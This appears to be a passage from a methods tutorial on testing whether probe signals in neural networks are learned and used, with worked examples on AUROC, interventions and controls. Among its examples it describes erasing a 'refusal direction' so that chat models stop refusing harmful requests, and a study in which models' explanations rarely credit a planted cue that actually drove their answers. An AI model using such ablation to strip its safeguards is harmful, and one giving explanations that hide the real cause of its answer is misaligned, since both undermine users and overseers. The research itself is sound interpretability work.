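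Othello-GPT is a small model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers who labelled each piece black or white could recover the board only with a nonlinear probe. Neel Nanda later found that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player whose turn it is. A piece's colour depends on both whose piece it is and whose turn it is, and the nonlinear probe had been combining the two. Insisting on linear probes can still mislead, since a negative result may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels.

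Even a linear probe can succeed on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden coordinates through a fixed random transformation into a small network. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the coordinates almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained. Kutluozen and colleagues then did the reverse and predicted the activations from the coordinates. At larger widths, the coordinates explained about 20% of the variation in the untrained network's activations. In a network 1,024 units wide, the coordinates explained 78% after ordinary training and 99% after training with a penalty on large weights.

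A separation claim still holds given this finding, because the untrained network's activations do carry the coordinates. But separation doesn't show that a network learned to represent the coordinates, or that they dominate its activations. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model is an easy check on whether the representation was learned.

None of these baselines would have caught the problem in the reasoning-mode experiment, where the probe picked up a real, easily read signal that was misidentified. Catching that problem requires a baseline built from surface features. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model trained on a benchmark's questions, requires both a randomised-label task and the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of items. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the probe's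 score is not evidence of anything beyond those surface differences.

When a claim is about a particular direction, other directions can serve as a further baseline. In Chameleon-7B, the probe that scored perfectly at every layer was separating navigation prompts from Boolean logic prompts. The appendices of *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* attribute its success to vocabulary, since one task is full of words like "left" and "forward" and the other of words like "True" and "and". The researchers also probed a single direction, the difference between the model's average text and image embeddings. At layer 5, this direction alone separated the tasks with 100% accuracy.

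The chosen direction was not unusually good at separating the tasks. Compared with 22 random directions, it was never more than about 1.45 standard deviations above their average at any layer. In a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, random directions averaged 82.5% accuracy on the same comparison, while the direction with the largest effect in interventions scored only 54%.

### Testing within each slice

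Accuracy is a poor measure when one label is much more common than the other. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of positives a classifier catches against its share of false alarms as the threshold varies. It equals the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting as half:

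AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

Here s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the positive and the negative example. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance.

A high AUROC over a mixed dataset can mislead. Suppose an agent attempts 100 runs in slice A, where 90 fail, and 100 runs in slice B, where 10 fail. Projecting its activations onto some direction gives 1 for every run in slice A and 0 for every run in slice B. Predicting failure whenever the projection is 1 gives 90 correct answers in each slice, or 90% accuracy. The AUROC, which compares each of the 100 failed runs with each of the 100 successful ones, is also 0.90 when ties count as half. Yet the projection can't distinguish failed runs from successful ones within either slice.

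| Failed run from | Successful run from | Number of pairs | Higher score | Contribution to AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 8,100 | Failed run | 0.81 |
| A | A | 900 | Tie | 0.045 |
| B | B | 900 | Tie | 0.045 |
| B | A | 100 | Successful run | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within either slice every pair is a tie, so the AUROC there is exactly 0.5. The direction identifies which slice a run belongs to but does not predict which runs in that slice will fail. Accuracy within the slices would not have revealed this, since it is still 90% in both.

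Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within slices + (1 − λ) × AUROC between slices

λ is the fraction of positive–negative pairs that come from the same slice. In the example it is 0.18, and the AUROC between slices is 8,100/8,200, or about 0.988, which gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90. With more slices λ usually shrinks, and the pooled score becomes almost blind to what happens inside them. If each problem appears only once in the data, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC contains no comparison between two attempts at the same problem.

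Real data can look much like the example. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) describes two programming tasks, one that an agent solved in nine of ten attempts and another that it solved in one of ten, which give the same pooled AUROC of 0.90 and within-task AUROC of 0.5. In the paper's full datasets, less than 0.07% of the pairs of successful and failed runs came from the same model attempting the same task. Going from chance to perfect prediction within tasks would therefore raise the pooled AUROC by less than 0.0004. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.945, while monitors that followed the early part of a run scored between 0.50 and 0.55 within tasks.

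The same thing happens with probes on activations. Bulut reconstructed a published method that predicts from the first few tokens whether a model will solve a maths problem. At the fourth token, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC among attempts at the same problem was 0.496.

A score of 0.5 within slices shows only that this probe does not separate the outcomes there; another probe might. A probe trained on pooled data mostly learns differences between slices, because most pairs compare examples from different slices. Bulut trained a probe on differences within problems and found a small average signal, concentrated in three problems. Before reporting that the information is absent, a researcher should also train a probe within slices.

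The relevant slices may be larger than single tasks. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUROC of 0.806 for predicting agents' successes, even though these averages cannot rank tasks within a benchmark. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced 0.715, because some agents are better than others. The slices therefore have to hold both the task and the agent fixed.

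A probe that works within slices should still be compared with a baseline that uses only surface features of the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a probe that ranked the correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question in 74% of held-out pairs, but a word-frequency classifier using the same 48 tokens reached 75%.

To address the vocabulary problem, the researchers probed Chameleon-7B on navigation prompts alone. A simulator replayed each set of instructions to find the walker's final position, and the probe had to predict whether it was ahead of or behind the starting point. At layer 5 the probe was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing the more common answer. This is much better evidence of spatial information than the perfect score for telling the tasks apart. However, in eight of the ten model configurations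 tested, the probe did best on this question at the embedding layer, before the model could have followed the instructions step by step. Simple cues, such as how often "forward" appears, may explain part of the result.

### Testing on new slices and changed inputs

Held-out examples from the same datasets share the quirks of the training examples, so the next test removes whole slices from training. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on 28 of 29 datasets and tested them on the remaining one, for each dataset in turn. The standard deviation of accuracy across the held-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.01 under ordinary five-fold cross-validation. A single average would hide this variation, so the report should give the score for each held-out slice. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* had more success with probes that flagged a type of error missing from their training data.

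A more demanding test changes the inputs so that the property no longer occurs together with its usual cues. Researchers often find "reasoning features" in a sparse autoencoder by picking the features that activate more on worked solutions than on ordinary text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the top 100 such features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature into text with no reasoning in it. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. Models often write "wait" when they reason, so a feature that responds to that word does separate reasoning from web text, but it is wrong to call it a "reasoning feature".

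The 45% to 90% range includes effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and Ma and colleagues counted each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting tokens. In their main models, 23% to 66% of features had effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

For the features that inserted tokens did not explain, Ma and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro write counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that barely activated it. All 248 features they examined this way failed the test. The test is strict, since up to ten rounds of deliberate search might also find counterexamples for features whose meaning nobody disputes. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features and say that a model may spread information about reasoning across many of them.

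Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) define the difference between these tests in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They studied π0.5, a model that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction. Let z(x) be the activations on input x, ζ(x) the feature of interest, and φ(z) = w·z + b a linear probe trained to estimate it.

- **Weak decodability:** φ has a low average error on held-out inputs from the training distribution.
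- **Strong decodability:** the same probe, without retraining, has a low error after a transformation T changes the factors that the feature depends on. Its output on T(x) must match the new value, ζ(T(x)).

As an example, they take the feature to be the height of whichever object the instruction mentions. If that object was always a red mug in training, a probe that only outputs the mug's height would pass the weak test. Changing the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" would show that the probe doesn't track the mentioned object. They also define steerability as whether editing the signal changes the robot's actions as it should, which tests whether the robot uses the signal.

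Their own probe estimated how much of a task remained, and explained 95% of the variance on ordinary held-out data. More flexible probes at the same layer also did far better with the true labels than with shuffled ones, so neither the weak test nor this control revealed the problem. But when they changed "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the same images, the probe's output was almost identical. Its output probably depended on the progress of the visible movement and not on the instruction.

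Bhardwaj and colleagues then retrained a probe at a later layer on data that included examples with swapped instructions, all labelled as no progress. The new probe responded to the swap but explained only 33% of the variance on ordinary data. They count this as strong decodability, but the evidence is weaker than their definition requires, because the probe was trained on swapped instructions that all had the same label. It may have learned to detect a mismatch between the instruction and the scene rather than progress on the new task.

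### Reporting a passed test

The claim should name the probe, the comparison and the range of inputs, and give the baseline next to the score. In the refusal example, an author whose probe has passed these tests can write (with invented numbers): "A linear probe on layer 12 separates prompts that the model refuses from prompts that it answers. Its AUROC is 0.88 within topics and 0.83 on topics absent from training, compared with 0.64 for a classifier that uses only the prompt's words and format. We did not test whether the model uses this signal."

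## Intervening on the signal to see whether the model uses it

A probe can separate prompts the model refuses from prompts it answers, both within every topic and on new topics, even if no later layer uses the signal the probe found. To test whether the model uses the signal, a researcher edits it while the model runs and compares the output with that of an unedited run. The edit can erase the information, replace it with the value from another input, or push the activations along a direction. The conclusions the researcher can draw depend on the type of edit.

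### Erase, swap or push

Let v be the probe's direction at some layer, scaled to length 1, and h the activations there. The dot product v·h is the reading along that direction. Suppose the reading is 3 on a typical harmful prompt, −1 on a typical harmless one, and 1 on average.

Erasing subtracts the reading:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The reading is now 0 for every prompt, so later layers cannot use v to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the model refuses fewer harmful prompts after this edit, its refusals depended on something that the edit removed. But the average reading is 1, so setting every reading to 0 also moves the average prompt towards the harmless side. Setting every reading to 1 avoids this shift.

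Swapping gives the prompt the reading of a donor prompt:

h′ = h + (v·h_donor − v·h)v

Swapping in the reading from a harmless donor prompt changes a harmful prompt's reading along v from 3 to −1. If v carries what the probe suggests, the model should now comply, and the reverse swap should make it refuse a harmless request. Swapping is a stricter test than erasing because random damage rarely produces the donor's answer. It also uses only readings the model produces by itself, although −1 may never occur naturally alongside the rest of a harmful prompt's activations.

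Pushing adds a fixed amount α of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

With α = 10, the harmful prompt's reading is 13. If the output changes, the direction can control the behaviour. Such a change is the weakest evidence about ordinary processing, since the model may never produce a reading of 13 on its own. In the three-unit network, pushing unit g far enough flipped every answer even though g held no information about the label.

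### From amnesic probing to completeness and selectivity

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues made erasure a standard follow-up to probing with a method they called *amnesic probing*. The researcher trains a linear classifier to predict a property from the model's activations, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats this on the edited activations until linear classifiers can no longer predict the property. The model then finishes its run on the edited activations. If it performs as well as before, it probably did not need the removed information. As *Decodability is Not Causality* summarises the result, a property's score under ordinary probing need not match its importance to the task.

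The method may leave some of the information behind, for example in a nonlinear form, or damage other information. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a score for each failure. Both scores rely on *validation probes*, which the researcher trains on separate data and uses only to inspect the edited activations.

*Completeness* measures how fully the edit changed the target property. Let P be the validation probe's probabilities after the edit and P* the probabilities that a perfect edit would give. P* assigns probability 1 to the new value for a swap, and 1/k to each of the property's k possible values for an erasure.

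completeness of a swap = 1 − δ(P, P*)

completeness of an erasure = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ(P, P*)

Here δ is the total variation distance, which for a property with two values is just the difference in the probability of either one. *Selectivity* measures how little the edit changed a property that it should have left alone:

selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

where m is the largest change possible from the starting probabilities. This is a property of an intervention, unlike Hewitt and Liang's selectivity, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity the edit's *reliability*.

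For example, suppose a swap should turn a singular subject into a plural one, and afterwards the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. Completeness is then 0.9. If the output of the probe for another noun's number falls from 0.8 to 0.6, m is 0.8 and selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. Reliability is about 0.82. An intervention that changed nothing would score 1 for selectivity and 0 for both completeness and reliability.

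Canby and colleagues compared six methods on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. Each method targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and was meant to preserve the number of the noun just before the blank ("keys"). INLP (the repeated procedure described above) and RLACE erase linear information. AlterRep uses INLP's classifiers to move an activation to the opposite side of their boundaries. The other three methods, adapted from adversarial attacks, move the activation along the gradient of a nonlinear probe until the probe predicts the other value, while keeping the activation close to the original. The table gives each method's reliability in the final layer at its best strength setting.

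| Method | Edit | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | – | – |
| AlterRep | Linear swap | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear swap | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PGD | Nonlinear swap | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | Nonlinear swap | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | – | – |

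For every method, increasing the strength of the edit made it more complete but less selective, though the nonlinear swaps lost little selectivity. The linear erasures tended to be much more selective than complete, so a researcher who uses one to erase a property and sees no change in behaviour may have left much of the property in place.

The strength setting matters for positive results too. More complete edits had larger effects on the choice of verb, but the nonlinear swaps had their largest effects at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity had dropped. Choosing the strength with the largest effect therefore tends to produce an edit that is too strong. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) also warns that collateral damage from powerful edits in general could be what changes the behaviour. Canby and colleagues suggest choosing the strength that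 maximises reliability before looking at behaviour.

A high reliability score does not rule out damage to other properties, because the selectivity score here checks only one of them, the number of one noun. The nonlinear swaps also work by changing one probe's prediction, and another probe then scores the result, so the two probes could share the same errors. Canby and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the comparison with linear validation probes, which gave similar results. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same scores to Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M and reports that a new method has perfect completeness and the best reliability on nearly every test.

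### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction as a whole can affect behaviour even if many of the features that point along it have no effect on it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues looked for this pattern in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and read its "True" or "False" response. At layer 20, a truth direction from earlier work separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

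They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the layer's activations into 16,384 features. Each feature i has a direction d_i and an activation f_i, which says how strongly it is present on a given input. They ranked the features in two ways, where w is the probe's direction and M is the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False":

probe alignment = |w·d_i|

output sensitivity = average of |∂M/∂f_i| over the statements

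The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features. The overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. This overlap is small, but two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average, so the rankings are related.

Tiwari and colleagues subtracted f_i·d_i from the residual stream for each feature in a set and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Subtracting 16 "shared" features, which rank near the top for both alignment and sensitivity, flipped 13% of answers, and subtracting 54 flipped 27%. "Probe-only" features, which rank high for alignment but not for sensitivity, flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%.

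The gap shrinks under stricter conditions. Across five resamples of the data, with 23 features per set, shared features flipped 10.5% of answers and probe-only features flipped 5.9%. When the researchers used half of the statements to find the direction and rank the features, and the other half to measure flips, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. That difference is about 30 answers on 800 statements, which is unlikely to be pure chance but is much smaller than the gap between 27% and 6%.

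They also checked *coherence*, the share of responses that were still "True" or "False". It was 100% for every set, so the model was still answering the question when its answers flipped. But this check cannot detect a bias towards one answer, and most of the flips went one way. In a run on 800 statements, the model initially answered "True" 710 times. Removing 16 shared features turned 86 of these answers into "False", and only 4 of the other 90 into "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

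Tiwari and colleagues expected this pattern, because removing a truth signal takes away support for the answer "True". However, a feature that makes the model more likely to say "True" regardless of the statement would produce the same pattern. The result shows that the features affect the answer, but not that they do so by carrying information about truth. Swapping the features' activations between true and false statements would be a better test, because if they carry that information, the effect should depend on whether the activations came from a true statement.

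The comparison is also partly circular. The experiment counts changes in the sign of M, and the shared set contains features selected because M is sensitive to them. The probe-only set excludes such features, so the shared set has some built-in advantage. Comparing more sets of 16 features, averaged over five seeds, helps to show how large that advantage is.

| Features removed | How they were chosen | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's reading |
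|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | Contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | Probe alignment and output sensitivity | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Probe-aligned | Probe alignment only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Output-sensitive | Output sensitivity only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

If output sensitivity guaranteed the result, the output-sensitive set should have come out on top. It flipped only 5.4% of answers. The reason is that the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a feature, while ablation removes all of it. To a first approximation, removing a set of features changes M by

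ΔM ≈ −Σ f_i · ∂M/∂f_i

so a feature with a steep gradient does little if it is barely active, and features with opposite signs cancel. The selection rule did not make the shared set's result inevitable.

The learned mask result is harder to reconcile with the paper's title. The mask's 16 features were those that contributed most to the probe's reading, counting both their alignment with the probe's direction and how strongly they fired. The selection used no information about the model's output, yet this set flipped the most answers and moved the probe's reading the most. Removing the whole truth direction flipped 18.1%, barely more than these 16 features did. In this model, then, the probe's direction and the features that supply most of its reading do affect the answers. Selecting features by alignment alone, without considering how strongly they fired, did not work.

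### Finding out what a route carries

The influence of a signal also depends on the layer. In Huang and Chang's counting vision transformer, shape tokens affected the output in the middle layers, although they were hard to read there, and had no effect in the final layers, where they were readable. Copying a shape's token from a two-shape image into the same image with that shape erased raised the count from 1 to 2, and copying the empty patch's token the other way lowered it from 2 to 1, but only in early layers. Huang and Chang suggest that the tokens first record what is at their own location and then gain some information about the total, which attention passes on to the classification token. They call this account preliminary, and it rests on 20 image pairs and a single trained model.

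Patching a whole token shows that something in it matters, but not which part. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, designed an experiment that could tell. They trained small transformers to convert a number N into base B and report the digit at position D, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

The formula suggests raising B to the power D, dividing N by the result, rounding down, and then taking the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, dividing 255 by 16 gives 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder after dividing 15 by 16 is 15. Three trained networks averaged 99.83% accuracy on held-out combinations of number and base.

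Linear probes made the step-by-step account look plausible. At the token for D, they explained essentially all the variance in B^D and 96% of the variance in the quotient N / B^D, while a regression on the raw values of N, B and D explained only 25% and 50%, respectively. But probes also recovered these quantities from untrained networks, in some cases almost as well.

Darade and Thorat next blocked attention from the output positions to the D token. Accuracy stayed at 99.75% when they blocked it in layers 4 to 9, but dropped to 35% when they blocked it in layers 1 to 9. The output positions therefore rely on information they receive from this token in the early layers.

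To find out what the output positions read from the D token, Darade and Thorat replaced the information those positions receive from it with the information from a donor run, and left the token's own activations unchanged. Each donor differed from the original input in only one of N, B or D. The networks gave the original answer every time the donor differed in N or B, and the donor's answer 99.84% of the time when it differed in D. If the output positions were reading the quotient here, a donor with a different N should have changed the answer. The D token contains a readable quotient, but only the digit position affects the answer along this route.

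Counting exact answers could miss an influence of N or B too small to change a digit. The networks may also compute a quotient at the output positions, which Darade and Thorat did not analyse. They claim only that the routes they identified do not carry the intermediate steps. A search for the important attention routes supported this claim, since it found mostly separate paths for N, B and D that meet at the output.

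### Comparing probe scores with performance

An easier approach is to compare many models and see whether those with better probe scores also perform better. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) did this for English grammar with 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's grammatical tree, which shows which word depends on which. They measured performance with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which the model should give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

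None of the three probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP accuracy. Of the benchmark's 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (as in "herself" or "themselves") showed a significant relationship. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained on word meanings, which should not capture grammar, significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms. They also compared the probe's success at finding the key grammatical link in individual sentences with the model's success at choosing the right sentence. In three of four difficult test sets, both succeeded or both failed only about 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

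These results are a good reason not to use a syntax probe's score as a measure of grammatical ability. They are much weaker evidence about whether the models use syntactic representations, and Agarwal and colleagues state that they did not intervene. Every model could depend on its syntactic representation and still differ from the others for unrelated reasons, such as vocabulary. The comparison could also easily have missed a modest relationship. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant at the 5% level, and the figures for the best-known of the three probes imply about 0.28.

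### Signals that the model does use

A signal that separates the inputs sometimes also controls the behaviour, and refusal is the best-known example. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found a direction by taking the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Erasing this direction from the residual stream stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The two edits have opposite effects, as the direction's content predicts. General damage to the model is a poor explanation for this, because it would account for lost refusals more easily than for new ones.

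In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) used an intervention to correct a classifier. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. The version built on Pythia-70M mostly learned gender. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, it got the profession right 62% of the time, while its output matched the person's gender 87% of the time.

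Marks and colleagues identified the 67 sparse autoencoder features with the largest estimated effect on the classifier's output. A person read the texts that activated each feature and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language. The researchers set those 55 features to zero.

| Pythia-70M classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
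|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| Features judged irrelevant removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier is least accurate on. After the edit, the output was almost unrelated to gender and accuracy on profession rose by 27 points, as expected from the features' labels. Random damage would be very unlikely to improve performance on the intended task. Removing 43 features from a classifier built on Gemma-2-2B also brought gender accuracy to 51.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but profession accuracy rose only from 68% to 76%. It reached 95% after the researchers retrained the classifier.

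The order of work probably contributed to this success. In a probing study, researchers start with a signal that separates the inputs and then test whether the model uses it. Marks and colleagues started with features that appeared to affect the output and then asked what those features meant, so they had already filtered out most of the unused information. The task also helped, because the training data guaranteed that gender would be a useful cue.

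### Why a null result does not prove disuse

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested a signal that separated its inputs well but had little effect when they steered with it. They studied the *realization effect*, a finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss that exists only on paper and less after one they have settled. From 756 matched pairs of prompts, they computed the signal as the average difference between realized and paper outcomes in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. On another 756 pairs, the realized version had the higher reading 91% of the time.

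They then added this direction at the last token while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. The median change was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "realized", but it also rose by 12 francs when they pushed towards "paper". If the direction controlled risk-taking, one push should have raised the wager and the other lowered it.

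The model may still use realization status when it chooses wagers. To check the method, Walsh and Barkett asked the model to classify each scenario as realized or paper, which the direction should affect if it affects anything. Steering strongly towards "realized" raised the share of "realized" answers only from 14% to 20%, and accuracy stayed near 50%. This check is hard to interpret because some prompts contained repeated instructions and the direction was slightly different. But if steering barely changes the model's answer to a direct question about realization, its failure to change wagers is weak evidence about how the model chooses them.

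The push may also have been too weak. The strongest had a size of 150. If Walsh and Barkett measured their readings on the same scale, the natural gap between realized and paper prompts was 413 on the validation pairs and 137 on the prompts that asked for a wager. A push that is too weak will do nothing in either direction, so they are wrong to rule out weakness on the grounds that a negative push should at least have reversed the effect. They limit their conclusion to this model, layer and type of steering, and list a search over layers as the next step.

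The other experiments in this section suggest more ways for a signal to matter and an edit to show nothing:

- The edit may miss the signal. Tiwari and colleagues also tried their method on a probe for cheating in code. The sparse autoencoder preserved only 26% of that probe's signal and left the rest in its reconstruction error, so removing features barely changed what the probe read. Nobody could have learned from this edit whether the model used the signal.
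- Later computation may overwrite the edit. In the counting transformer, the classification token held a readable count by the middle layers, but patching it there had no effect. Huang and Chang suggest that attention was still writing to the token, which would have replaced the patched value.
- Effects may cancel. In Gemma, removing the top 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, while removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the additional features pushed the answer the other way.
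- The measure may be too coarse. Removing 16 shared features flipped no answers to affirmative statements about animal classes, possibly because the model's margin was too large for a small edit to reverse. Measuring the change in logits could have revealed an effect.

The model may also hold backup copies of the signal, as in the version of the three-unit network where either of two units is enough to produce the answer.

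A null result is therefore more informative if the researcher shows that the edit changed the signal, tries several layers and positions, and reports how large an effect the experiment could have detected. The experiment also needs a positive control, a case where the same kind of edit does change the behaviour. Darade and Thorat's experiment included one. Donors with a different N or B changed nothing, and this result is credible because the same replacement, along the same route, changed almost every answer when the donor had a different D.

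## Choosing the control that an effect must beat

If erasing a refusal direction lowers the refusal rate, the direction may carry the model's judgement that a request is harmful. But the model might refuse less after any edit of that size at that layer. The change in behaviour is evidence about the variable named in the claim only if it exceeds the effect of a similar edit that leaves the variable out. Eftekharizadeh writes this as

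specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

Here Δ is the change in the output, I_C is the edit that should act through the variable C, and I₀ is a matched control that uses the same procedure at the same place but carries no information about C.

### What each control rules out

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Any edit at this layer changes the behaviour | The random edit was too small to matter |
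| Random direction matched to the activation geometry | Any direction along which activations vary a lot has this effect | The two edits still differ in size |
| Edit of the same size | A bigger disturbance has a bigger effect | Any activation from another run has this effect |
| Donor with a different value | The content of the donor makes no difference | The fitting procedure finds influential directions whatever the labels are |
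| Direction fitted to scrambled labels | The procedure would have done as well without the variable | The edit works through a route the model does not normally use |

A random direction is a weak control because activations vary much more along some directions than others. In a space of 2,500 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about a fiftieth of the activation's length. Drawing the direction instead from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations favours directions along which activations vary more.

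Erasing directions of equal length can still change an activation by different amounts. If the activation's projection is 3 on the fitted direction and 0.1 on the control, erasing the fitted direction makes an edit thirty times as large. An *edit-size audit* reports the size of both edits.

Scrambled labels are already used as a baseline for a probe's accuracy. A researcher can also fit a control direction to them and measure the effect of editing it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends repeating the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. The title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers using standard methods found signs of social emotion in the brain of a dead salmon.

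### Does an explanation use the cause of the answer?

Eftekharizadeh used these controls to study whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing X by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22%. The explanations credited the cue in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

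To test whether the explanation used the cue anyway, Eftekharizadeh fixed the answer at X, asked the model why it had chosen X, and compared the cue for X with a cue for another wrong option, X′. Eftekharizadeh split the 2,116 questions into 202 for developing the methods, 298 for settling and checking the remaining choices, and 1,616 for the final test. Eftekharizadeh finalised the layer, controls and thresholds before opening the test set, then ran one test analysis per model, each on a preset sample of 200 to 500 questions.

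One kind of evidence was that a few components carry most of the cue's effect, and the control was random sets of components of the same kind from the same layers. In the explanation, the top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as the random sets on one group of questions, but 1.85 times as much on another, below the required ratio of 2.

Another was that activations from the answering run change the explanation when copied into it. At first, this moved the probabilities for the explanation's next token about a fifth as far as actually changing the cue did. The control was a donor with the cue for X′, which lets the effect be split into a generic and a cue-specific part:

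generic part = (Δ_X + Δ_X′) / 2

cue-specific part = (Δ_X′ − Δ_X) / 2

The effects were 0.194 with the original cue and 0.189 with the other, so almost all the movement was generic. Eftekharizadeh traced it to a misalignment that had put activations from the cue's words onto other words. With the positions corrected, the cue-specific part was −0.0009, with an interval from −0.020 to 0.011. This rules out a large transfer of the cue's identity but not one of about 1%. Neither method advanced beyond the development set.

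The last kind of evidence was a direction that carries the cue's identity. Eftekharizadeh modelled each activation as a question effect plus an option effect:

h = α(question) + β(option) + noise

Subtracting the activation under one cue from the activation under the other cancels the question effect and leaves the direction, β(X′) − β(X). On held-out questions, these fitted differences explained 94% to 97% of the variation (R²). At the last token before the answer, Eftekharizadeh then erased the activation's component along this direction or replaced it with its value under the other cue. An effect of 1 means the edit moved the explanation's next-token probabilities as far as changing the cue did.

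| Model | R² | Effect of erasing | Effect of swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.94 | 0.0000 | −0.0002 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.97 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.0028 | 0.0000 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.94 | −0.0006 | 0.0005 |

To pass, an effect had to be distinguishable from zero and more than twice the upper end of the 95% interval for the control's effect. The control's effect also had to lie within ±0.10, but this rule excluded nothing because 0.10 is about 35 times the largest cue effect in the study.

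In Llama-3.2-3B, the result depended on the control. Erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0028. This clearly beat the geometry-matched direction, which moved the output slightly the other way even though its edits were about 1.9 times as large. But directions fitted to scrambled labels, with edits about as large as the cue's, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The remaining 24% to 39%, the excess over this control, is about a thousandth of the effect of changing the cue. It was distinguishable from zero in only two of the three scramblings, so the result fails the preset rule, but this doesn't show that the cue-specific effect is zero.

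The scrambled control may also be too strict. Scrambling changes the labels but not the activations, so the direction fitted to scrambled labels is still a combination of real differences between cues. Erasing that direction could remove some information about the cue, and subtracting the control's effect would then remove part of the real effect. Eftekharizadeh calls the comparison a stress test because scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit compares.

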